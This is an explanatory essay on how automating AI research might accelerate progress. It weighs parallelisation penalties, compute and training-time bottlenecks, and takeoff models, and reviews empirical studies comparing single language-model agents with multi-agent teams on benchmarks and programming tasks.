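A single researcher knows what they have already tried, so they don't duplicate their own work when they speed up. If headcount rises by a factor of n and speed by a factor of k, effective labour rises by a factor of k × n^λ, where λ accounts for duplicated work between researchers.

| Exponent λ | Headcount needed for ten times the labour | Labour from 50 times the headcount |
|---|---|---|
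| 1 | 10 times | 50 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 15 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 3.2 times |

In every row, researchers who work ten times as fast do ten times the labour. Output also rises tenfold if nothing else limits the work.

AutomatedCorp has about 162 times NormalCorp's effective labour, a factor of 50 from speed multiplied by 3.2 from headcount. With only 4,000 researchers at the higher speed, it would still have 50 times NormalCorp's effective labour. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that each fast copy needs about ten H100s, so 200,000 copies use two million, a fifth of the 10 million the company would own in one calendar year. Four thousand copies would use only 40,000, leaving nearly all the chips for experiments. If the same two million chips could instead run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed, effective labour would rise another fivefold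 (10^0.7). On these assumptions, the company should increase speed before headcount as long as the hardware allows.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* worried that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. A reply pointed out that with an exponent of 0.4 on headcount, a 50-fold rise in headcount equals only about a fivefold rise in speed. Losing most of that benefit would matter much less than losing the speed.

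The evidence for any of these exponents is thin. The reply's writer chose 0.4 because it was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from some studies of software engineering. But the studies of open-source projects described earlier found exponents both above and below 1, depending on the method. Their largest teams had little more than a thousand contributors, so they are very little evidence about going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000.

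### Computing for experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by training and testing models, which takes computing power as well as thought. For every hour a researcher works, SlowCorp has 625,000 chip-hours available, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. One commenter wondered how SlowCorp's researchers would use so many. Making researchers faster doesn't relieve a shortage of computing power, because one fast researcher needs as many experiments in a given time as several slow ones.

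Greenblatt and Lifland already allow for a large loss of this kind in their guess, since they expect 162 times the labour, done by better researchers, to produce only about 20 times the progress. They also expect experiments to need less compute, and suggest that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, a week on 100 H100s might be enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

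Another commenter thought of an AI workforce as more people, each with longer to think between experiments, and suspected that the extra thinking has quickly diminishing returns. If researchers develop "research taste", their judgement about which experiments are worth running, mainly by running experiments, then 50 years of thinking with one year's worth of experiments would produce a much less experienced researcher than 50 ordinary years. This objection applies specifically to speed, whereas the exponent λ applies only to headcount.

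Greenblatt and Lifland reply to the general objection by pointing out that AI research uses more than ten million times as much computing as it did in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared. They infer that the amount of computing can vary widely before either labour or computing becomes a bottleneck. A commenter answered that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed since 2012. On this view, AutomatedCorp would run out of useful experiments even though it could run a great many small ones.

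The dispute is about whether small experiments show what works in large models. Some evidently do, because researchers still use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other methods that they developed on much smaller systems. Other methods fail when researchers scale them up. One commenter guessed that companies test a new training method within a factor of 100 of its final scale before they adopt it, but said they had no inside knowledge. The original objector asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which were probably too weak to show any effect.

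AutomatedCorp could also settle for smaller models. Someone replying in the discussion estimated that it might use a thousandth of the computing for its final training run, and so give up the equivalent of a little more than four years of progress in algorithms. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make up that loss in about eleven weeks. The objector agreed that the strategy was plausible. But it works only if research on the smaller models goes 20 times as fast.

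### Training runs that take months

Training a new model can take months, and waiting for it limits what a company gains from faster researchers. To make progress 20 times as fast, a company must do in just over 18 days what used to take a year. If everything else runs 50 times as fast, unavoidable waiting can take up at most about 11 of those days. Training time counts towards the 11 days only when researchers can't fill it with other work.

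In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) name training time and the fixed supply of computing for experiments as two major obstacles to very rapid progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which the length of the development cycle limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next once research goes fast enough.

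Eth and Davidson think companies could work around this, because better algorithms reduce the computing that a given training run needs. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year and automation makes it improve 20 times as fast, then after one month a company could repeat a three-month run in about two weeks on the same chips. But companies usually use such gains to train a better model for just as long. To keep accelerating, they would have to use part of each gain to shorten their runs.

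Adding chips is a less certain way to shorten a training run. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's piece doubted that ten times as many chips would make training ten times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this problem and imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. The commenter found that hard to do and thought the difficulty had caused their low opinion of SlowCorp. Readers who judge SlowCorp harshly for the same reason will overestimate how much AutomatedCorp gains from faster researchers.

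### Whether a gain mirrors a loss

The thought experiment uses the harm from losing labour to estimate the benefit from adding it. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves give a counterexample. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't help much. Similarly, an AI company that has balanced its spending on staff and chips might be badly hurt by losing labour but gain little from adding it.

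How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing. The table shows two simple cases, neither of which is theirs. Both use their changes in effective labour (about 154 times less at SlowCorp and 162 times more at AutomatedCorp), leave out the differences in quality, and keep computing fixed.

| Assumption | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Progress grows with the square root of labour | 12 times | 13 times |
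| Thinking and experiments alternate, and each takes half of NormalCorp's time | 78 times | 2 times |

If labour can always make up for scarce computing, AutomatedCorp's gain mirrors SlowCorp's loss. If it can't, SlowCorp's bad year is almost no guide to AutomatedCorp's. A reader can therefore be sure that SlowCorp would do very badly and still, without contradiction, expect only a doubling from automation.

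Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the real situation resembles the second case. Companies can't pay people to think much faster, so they never chose today's thinking speed as the best match for their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better than a median researcher, but have as much computing power as we do. To these aliens, human research would look like AutomatedCorp. If they would gain a lot by becoming as fast as us, we need a specific reason to think that the gains from speed stop at human level.

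That answers the general claim that human speed is special, but experiments could still be the bottleneck now. Evidence on how well labour substitutes for computing would help most. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for such evidence in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but found nothing conclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of each or, more cheaply, ask managers how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

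A commenter raised a different problem with SlowCorp. AI companies have adapted their methods to the amount of labour they have for each chip, so a company that suddenly lost most of its labour would do much worse than one that had always had so little. The company used to having little labour would have automated more of its experiments long ago and learned to finish its largest training runs in a day. AutomatedCorp also starts with unsuitable methods, but it has plenty of labour to change them. The fair comparison is therefore with a SlowCorp that has had time to adapt. Its disadvantage would be smaller, which implies a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp. The commenter tried to imagine such a company but gave up.

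SlowCorp also loses more than AutomatedCorp gains, relative to NormalCorp, for two smaller reasons. People waste time when they start a task or switch to another, so a week is probably less than a fiftieth as useful as a year. The best researchers may matter more than typical ones, and SlowCorp loses all of its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of people NormalCorp already has.

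### Forethought's ratio and Cunningham's threshold

Greenblatt and Lifland treat speed and headcount separately, while Eth and Davidson mostly reason about having more researchers. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and conclude that the software has probably improved faster. In their model, AI systems that fully automate AI research could therefore keep accelerating it without new hardware.

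A comparison of this kind isn't enough to determine λ. In Jones's formula, efficiency (A) grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the number of researchers. If that rate is steady, growth in L must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β. The historical record therefore gives only this ratio. If researchers and efficiency both triple every year, the ratio is 1, which fits λ = β = 0.7 and λ = β = 0.3 equally well.

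If headcount suddenly rises 50-fold, progress is at first 15 times as fast with λ at 0.7, but only 3.2 times as fast with λ at 0.3. The difference shrinks over time because the higher λ comes with a higher β, which makes new ideas harder to find sooner. If headcount then stays constant, a 50-fold gain in efficiency, which would normally take 3.6 years, takes 1.2 years with the higher λ and 2.1 years with the lower. The historical record also contains no test of working speed, because the field has gained many more researchers but no faster ones.

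Older forecasts of full automation can shift by years when the assumed exponent changes. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that put full automation in 2040 on his best-guess settings, with an exponent of 0.7. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* lowers the exponent to 0.1 and finds that full automation comes five years later. With Davidson's more aggressive settings, which put full automation in 2027 before the exponent is lowered, the delay is two years.

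Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate λ separately either. They combine human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers into a single measure of research effort. They assume that this measure and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so their combined return to research is about 1. They measure AI labour by the computing that runs the AI researchers, adjusted for how capable those researchers are. Ten copies at ordinary speed therefore count the same as one copy at ten times the speed if both use the same amount of computing. This means the model can't show which a company should prefer.

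Cunningham and colleagues' main result is that progress sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, raises research effort by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual effect, they use a report from engineers at Anthropic that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between two Claude models, this gain is about 9% a point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

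### Better judgement or a limit on useful headcount

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group Lifland works with, separates coding from research taste. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. As coding improves, the computing available for experiments increasingly limits progress, so further gains in coding matter less and less. In the fastest scenarios, taste keeps improving and drives the acceleration. On this account, a company that cannot run enough experiments should seek better researchers rather than more or faster ones.

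The developers say that data support only some of their parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In their fastest simulations, superintelligence arrives a few months after AI research is fully automated, while in the slowest, the acceleration dies out until the company gets more computing. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of labour could make the shortage less severe by moving to research that needs fewer experiments. The model does not include this possibility.

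Trammell rejects the constant exponent because even an exponent of 0.3 implies that every doubling of headcount speeds up progress by another 23%, without limit. His example is a robot factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes. He proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools for dividing and combining work can absorb.

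If those tools could coordinate at most 20,000 researchers, the other 180,000 at AutomatedCorp would contribute nothing, but the 20,000 would still work 50 times as fast. Speed therefore avoids the part of Trammell's limit that comes from coordination, but not the part that comes from experiments whose steps have to happen in order. Speeding up those experiments requires faster chips or better methods.

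Trammell expects the limit to rise sharply when software takes over, because AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results directly. After that, it rises only as fast as the tools improve, and improving them is a research problem. If the tools improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, progress could still explode, but later than the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

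He says the question "has barely been studied" and suggests an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that number can rise with better coordination tools. Running groups of the same size at several speeds would also show how much progress a faster agent adds.

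## One agent or several on the same token budget

Trammell's experiment would need large groups of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller one in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, comparing a single agent with teams of three or four on the same token budget. Where one agent does a job as well as a team of three on the same number of tokens, a firm could replace the team with one agent that runs three times as fast, provided that it doesn't have to wait for tools and fast tokens cost no more than slow ones.

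### Gains in finance and losses in crafting

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents attempt the task without communicating, and a further step joins their answers end to end. This team is weaker than it needed to be, because nothing compares the answers or takes a vote. In a decentralised team, three agents debate the task for three rounds. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator splits the task among three workers and combines their results, for up to five rounds. A hybrid team is a centralised team whose workers can also message one another.

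They tested these five layouts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the best and worst teams.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
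|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office jobs such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
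| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In finance, the centralised team had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. Averaged over all benchmarks and team layouts, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but that average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Teams would do about 15% worse without Finance Agent and about 10% better without PlanCraft.

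The agents' records show why these two benchmarks differ so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work, while the others used tokens on messages.

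In finance, the single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the centralised team, one agent read the news and regulation, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. Each part could be understood without the others, much like the separate problems in Garicano's model.

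Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and suggested that teams help below about 0.40. But Finance Agent, which had the best results, scored 0.407, and PlanCraft, which had the worst, scored 0.419. The score also partly reflects how much teams had struggled on each benchmark, so it is poorly suited to predicting whether they will struggle.

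The losses in software repair were small, but Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. The repair losses may have been smaller because each SWE-bench task asks for a fix to one reported problem, which leaves less work to divide and so less to get wrong.

### Whether the budgets were equal

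Teams took more turns than the single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Layout | Agents | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent | 3 | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 3 | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 4 | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 4 | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues call the percentages coordination overhead and at one point describe them as extra tokens. But the percentages match the turn counts exactly (11.4 divided by 7.2 is 1.58), and the token budget was supposed to be the same for every system, at an average of 4,800 per task. That gives the single agent about 670 tokens per turn, a centralised team 170 and a hybrid team 110. Turn counts don't measure completion time either, since several agents can each take a turn at the same time.

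The teams probably used more tokens than the single agent. If both had used the same number, their successes per thousand tokens would differ only as much as their success rates. Yet Kim and colleagues report 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for centralised teams on this measure, although the two succeeded almost equally often, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. They also limited the single agent to 10 steps but allowed the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 in total.

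Extra computing would have favoured the teams, so the single agent's near tie with the best layouts is more impressive than it looks. Some of the gain in finance may also come from more searching rather than from dividing the work. A single agent with 45 steps might have done the same searching, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. That test would have been useful because a faster agent could take the extra steps in the same wall-clock time.

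*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) provides a simple way to work out what coordination costs when the budget really is fixed. A message of m tokens costs about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If n workers each send one message to an orchestrator and the total budget is B, each worker has

B/n − 2m

tokens left to think with, before counting the orchestrator's own thinking. With 4,800 tokens and messages of 300, three workers have 1,000 each, four have 600, and eight have none.

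The same work gives a limit on an orchestrator's span of control. A language model can read only a certain number of tokens at once, called its context window. If the window holds W tokens and each report is m tokens long, the orchestrator can read at most W/m reports together. For a 100,000-token window and 5,000-token reports, the limit is 20. Running the orchestrator faster doesn't raise this limit, whereas in the model based on Garicano's, a manager's span rises with the manager's speed. To handle more reports, an orchestrator at its limit needs shorter reports, a larger window or another level of management. It could also read the reports in batches and keep notes, at the risk of losing details.

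### How turns grow with the team

The preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first appeared in December 2025 with four benchmarks. The 2026 revision, with six, still states that the number of turns grows with the number of agents n as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The number of turns grows more than in proportion to the number of agents, but in a large team it grows more slowly than the number of possible pairs. For ten agents the formula gives 157 turns, or about 30 tokens a turn on a budget of 4,800. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

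The formula rests on very little evidence about team size. In the main experiment, n was only 1, 3 or 4. Both four-agent layouts had an orchestrator and neither three-agent layout did, so the effect of a fourth agent can't be separated from that of an orchestrator. The formula also gives 24 turns for both independent and decentralised teams, because they were the same size, but independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralised teams took 26.1.

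Kim and colleagues ran preliminary trials with up to nine agents, using two of Google's models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, which counts against a ceiling of three or four. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked at a smaller size, and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents.

They also fitted a curve in which success rises with the logarithm of messages per turn and levels off at about 0.4 messages per turn. Only three of the layouts exchange messages. The curve predicts a 33% success rate for hybrid teams, but their actual rate was 45%.

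### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that teams help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and do harm if it succeeds more often. A plausible explanation is that an agent that already does well leaves the team few mistakes to correct, but the team still has to coordinate its work.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 combinations to predict success. Kim and colleagues first rescaled every variable so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. In these units, the effect of a larger team on success is

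0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate. The effect is zero when P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, slightly above the average, and they convert this into a success rate of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The coefficient of −0.236 looked significant (p = 0.004) until Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity between results on the same benchmark, which raised p to 0.105. They nevertheless say that the threshold still holds after this correction. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate by itself does remain significant, but it shows only that teams also do better on tasks that are easy for a single agent.

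A separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench seems more convincing. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the comparison used whichever of the four teams did best, and a firm has to choose its layout beforehand. The rule recommends a team when a model scores below 45% alone, as six models did on Terminal-Bench. The centralised team beat the single agent with two of those models, tied with two and lost with two.

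Chance could also produce part of this pattern. Each success rate came from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If a single agent scores low through bad luck, almost any team appears to improve on it, and if it scores high through good luck, the team appears to do harm. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that comparing a gain with its starting point creates a downward slope even when ability has no effect on the gain. They avoided the problem in their own study by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

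### Errors and predictions

Kim and colleagues also report how much each layout amplifies errors compared with a single agent. Independent teams, in which nobody checks anyone else's work, amplify them 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures between agents, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Failure rates differed much less, with independent teams failing on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, a ratio of 1.2.

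The estimate is hard to interpret because the same study counts no coordination failures in independent teams. There is better evidence that an orchestrator's checks help. Centralised teams overlooked information they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16 to 25% for the single agent, but their overall success rate was no higher.

Error amplification didn't significantly predict success in the regression (p = 0.66), but this doesn't show that errors are harmless. Each of the five layouts has a single error amplification value for all benchmarks, so the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of errors from that of extra turns or any other feature of a layout.

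The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success on combinations left out of the fit. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add almost nothing to the full regression's predictions.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the earlier results, says that the method identifies the best layout for 87% of unseen tasks. In the revised preprint, the 87% applies to unseen combinations from benchmarks already in the data, and predicting success on a new benchmark was difficult. Predicting results for new models was also difficult. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula predicted that a hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams reached 39 to 44%,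 and a centralised or decentralised team did better with all three models.

The best teams of these newer models succeeded 48 to 50% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-5.2 alone and 34 to 36% for the two Gemini models alone. So teams can still help fairly recent models search the web.

A few trials on the same benchmark mixed strong and weak models within one team. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the trials don't support the idea that a firm should spend its money on the manager rather than the workers.

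### Stricter comparisons

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a single agent. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, rewriting a message can't add information about its original subject. An agent that works only from another agent's summary therefore has at most the information the other agent had. If a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read, dividing the same reasoning among several agents can lose information but can't add any.

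In a Stanford study, researchers gave a single agent and various teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several steps of reasoning. The single agent did at least as well as the teams in nearly every case. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the tests covered four models and five kinds of team, and that the single agent also used far fewer resources.

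Teams did better than single agents when Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted much of the text. Models don't make perfect use of what they read and tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long document, so dividing the text can help each agent find what matters. Speed alone doesn't fix this, but a fast agent could imitate the team by reading the text in short pieces, one after another.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team had a strict but generous token limit, four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

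The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. Its success rate was about 30 percentage points lower on average. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the single agent clearly succeeded less than 45% of the time, which is where the rule predicts a gain from using a team. Running out of tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the average gap. Without a token limit, the team caught up in one of the two combinations, using 5.5 times the single agent's tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other.

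Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so an orchestrator can't divide the job in advance. The team's orchestrator also never saw the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a very small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the experiment with that correction. They also tried a single agent that planned and reviewed its own work under the team's token limit. With one model at the phone company, it succeeded 36% of the time and the team 12%. Either dividing the work or hiding the tool definitions from the orchestrator therefore hurt the team, rather than the extra planning.

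Better training may reduce such losses. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Most of the models in these comparisons probably had little such training. With more of it, agents might need fewer turns to divide a financial question well, but they would gain nothing by dividing the work of crafting a diorite wall.

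## Speed gained by teams of one to five agents

Kim and colleagues measured how often teams of agents succeed, but not how much sooner they finish. Mieczkowski and colleagues timed teams of one to five copies of the same model on a job of twenty small programming subtasks, and compared the speedup with the limit from Amdahl's law.

### Subtasks assigned in advance

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The three jobs were to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse sales data and write a library for drawing graphics. Each subtask was to write one function in its own file, to a detailed specification. A program assigned the subtasks before the agents started, so they didn't have to agree on who would do what.

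Mieczkowski and colleagues set the parallelisable share p by making some subtasks depend on others. In the mathematical library, for example, the function for the variance needed the function for the mean, which needed the function for the sum. One agent did each whole chain. The table gives Amdahl's limit on the speedup for each version of the job.

| Parallelisable share | Subtasks in the chain | Independent subtasks | Limit, two agents | Limit, three agents | Limit, five agents |
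|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The most parallel jobs gained the most, with a typical speedup of 2.19 times. The most serial jobs gained 1.13 times on average, close to the maximum under Amdahl's law, and the mixed jobs came in between. Even on the parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit set by Amdahl's law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short, but there were too few runs to conclude that it reached the limit.

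Teams could exceed the speedup given by Amdahl's formula on these jobs, because the formula assumes that no independent work goes on while one agent does the chain. If all subtasks take equally long, two agents could finish the mixed job twice as fast as one, compared with 1.3 times under the formula, if one did the chain of ten and the other did the ten independent subtasks. Five agents with four subtasks each could finish the most parallel job five times as fast, compared with 3.6 times under the formula. The teams therefore lost more to coordination and poor division of work than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

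The speedups are based on how long the agents took to report all twenty subtasks done, whether or not the code passed its tests.

Running one agent faster would have helped equally in all three versions. To match the typical team, it would have needed 2.19 times its normal speed on the parallel jobs but only 1.13 times on the serial ones. To match five agents working at Amdahl's limit on the parallel jobs, it would have needed 3.6 times, or five times if it spent a tenth of its time waiting for tests. Under Amdahl's formula, one agent at double speed with no waiting would match any number of normal-speed agents on the mixed jobs and beat any number on the serial ones.

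The teams on serial jobs also used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average. One agent running 1.13 times as fast would have been cheaper even if each of its tokens had cost five times as much. Much of the extra use was idle talk, because every agent replied in every round, even when it had no work to do. In one mixed job, 45% of the replies from a Gemini team achieved nothing. An agent with no subtasks left offered to take over another agent's, congratulated its teammate on each finished function, and then said it would stand by and cheer.

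### Subtasks the agents chose themselves

In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the work themselves. Each round, they saw a list of all twenty subtasks with their owners and progress, and could claim any free subtask whose prerequisites were done.

| Median | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Token multiple minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |
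| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than a single agent at normal speed. The true slowdown is probably larger, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and left out those that still failed. Only self-organised teams needed repeats: 60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and five with Gemini.

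Many of the tests failed because agents interfered with each other's work. Some edited the same file at the same time, some replaced a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and some tried to write a function before the functions it needed existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The software locked a file while an agent was writing to it, but the lock couldn't stop the next agent from overwriting the result.

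Self-organised teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed nothing. One Claude agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds, in the same words each time, that it was blocked. Token use grew with team size, but the speedup did not.

Self-organisation may work better when agents share their findings as well as a task list. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents claim tasks from a queue and publish their findings for all the others to read. The paper reports that agents in this system are faster and more accurate on long jobs than agents in designs with a main agent. It attributes the same two kinds of waste, waiting for others and redoing a colleague's work, to how agents communicate. The poor results of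 Mieczkowski's self-organised teams may therefore be due as much to the bare task list as to the lack of a manager.

### One slow member

Self-organised teams did better on one measure, the time lost to their slowest member. Mieczkowski and colleagues calculated how much longer the slowest agent took than the average in each round. The gap was larger in teams with fixed assignments, because nobody else could take over a slow agent's subtasks. In those teams it was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on parallel ones, and it grew with team size.

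A larger team is more likely to have at least one slow reply in a given round. Suppose that a reply normally takes 10 seconds but one in ten takes 20. A single agent then averages 11 seconds per reply. If a round ends only when all five agents in a team have answered, at least one reply is slow in 41% of rounds, and the average round takes about 14 seconds. Even with perfectly divided work and no messages, the team would be only 3.9 times as fast as one agent. A single fast agent also has slow replies, but they delay only its own work.

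Computer networks deal with slow machines by giving the same task to a second machine and using whichever result arrives first. A team of agents could do the same, but it would use more tokens. In these experiments, self-organised teams saved much less time by picking up unfinished work than they lost to conflicts.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Writing twenty fully specified functions is a well-defined task. In a much larger test, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

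The agents organised themselves without an orchestrator. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software that stored the code forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

At first, the agents could easily divide the work because the compiler failed many separate tests, and each agent could pick a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile, such as a database. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all sixteen agents met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, making no better progress than one agent would have.

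Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. Each agent's test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. A working kernel showed that the selected files had compiled correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could find the fault among those files by compiling some of them with GCC instead. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

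A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose the new compiler gets 20 of the kernel's files wrong and each agent uses it on a random 5% of all files. Each agent then gets one faulty file on average, and two agents share a faulty file only about 5% of the time. Before the change, they hit the same fault every time.

The bugs and the kernel were the same as before, but nearly all of the debugging could now be done in parallel, up from almost none. This share, p in Amdahl's formula, depended here on how Carlini divided the job, although it looks like a property of the job itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the project to show that each agent needs a separate failure, component or set of test cases, because telling every agent to fix the compiler doesn't divide the work.

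The new division of work had limits. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs. The method needed a finished compiler for the same language, and a team building something new would have no equivalent. Carlini also devised the method himself and put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment, so InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is right to qualify "without Human Intervention" with "Almost".

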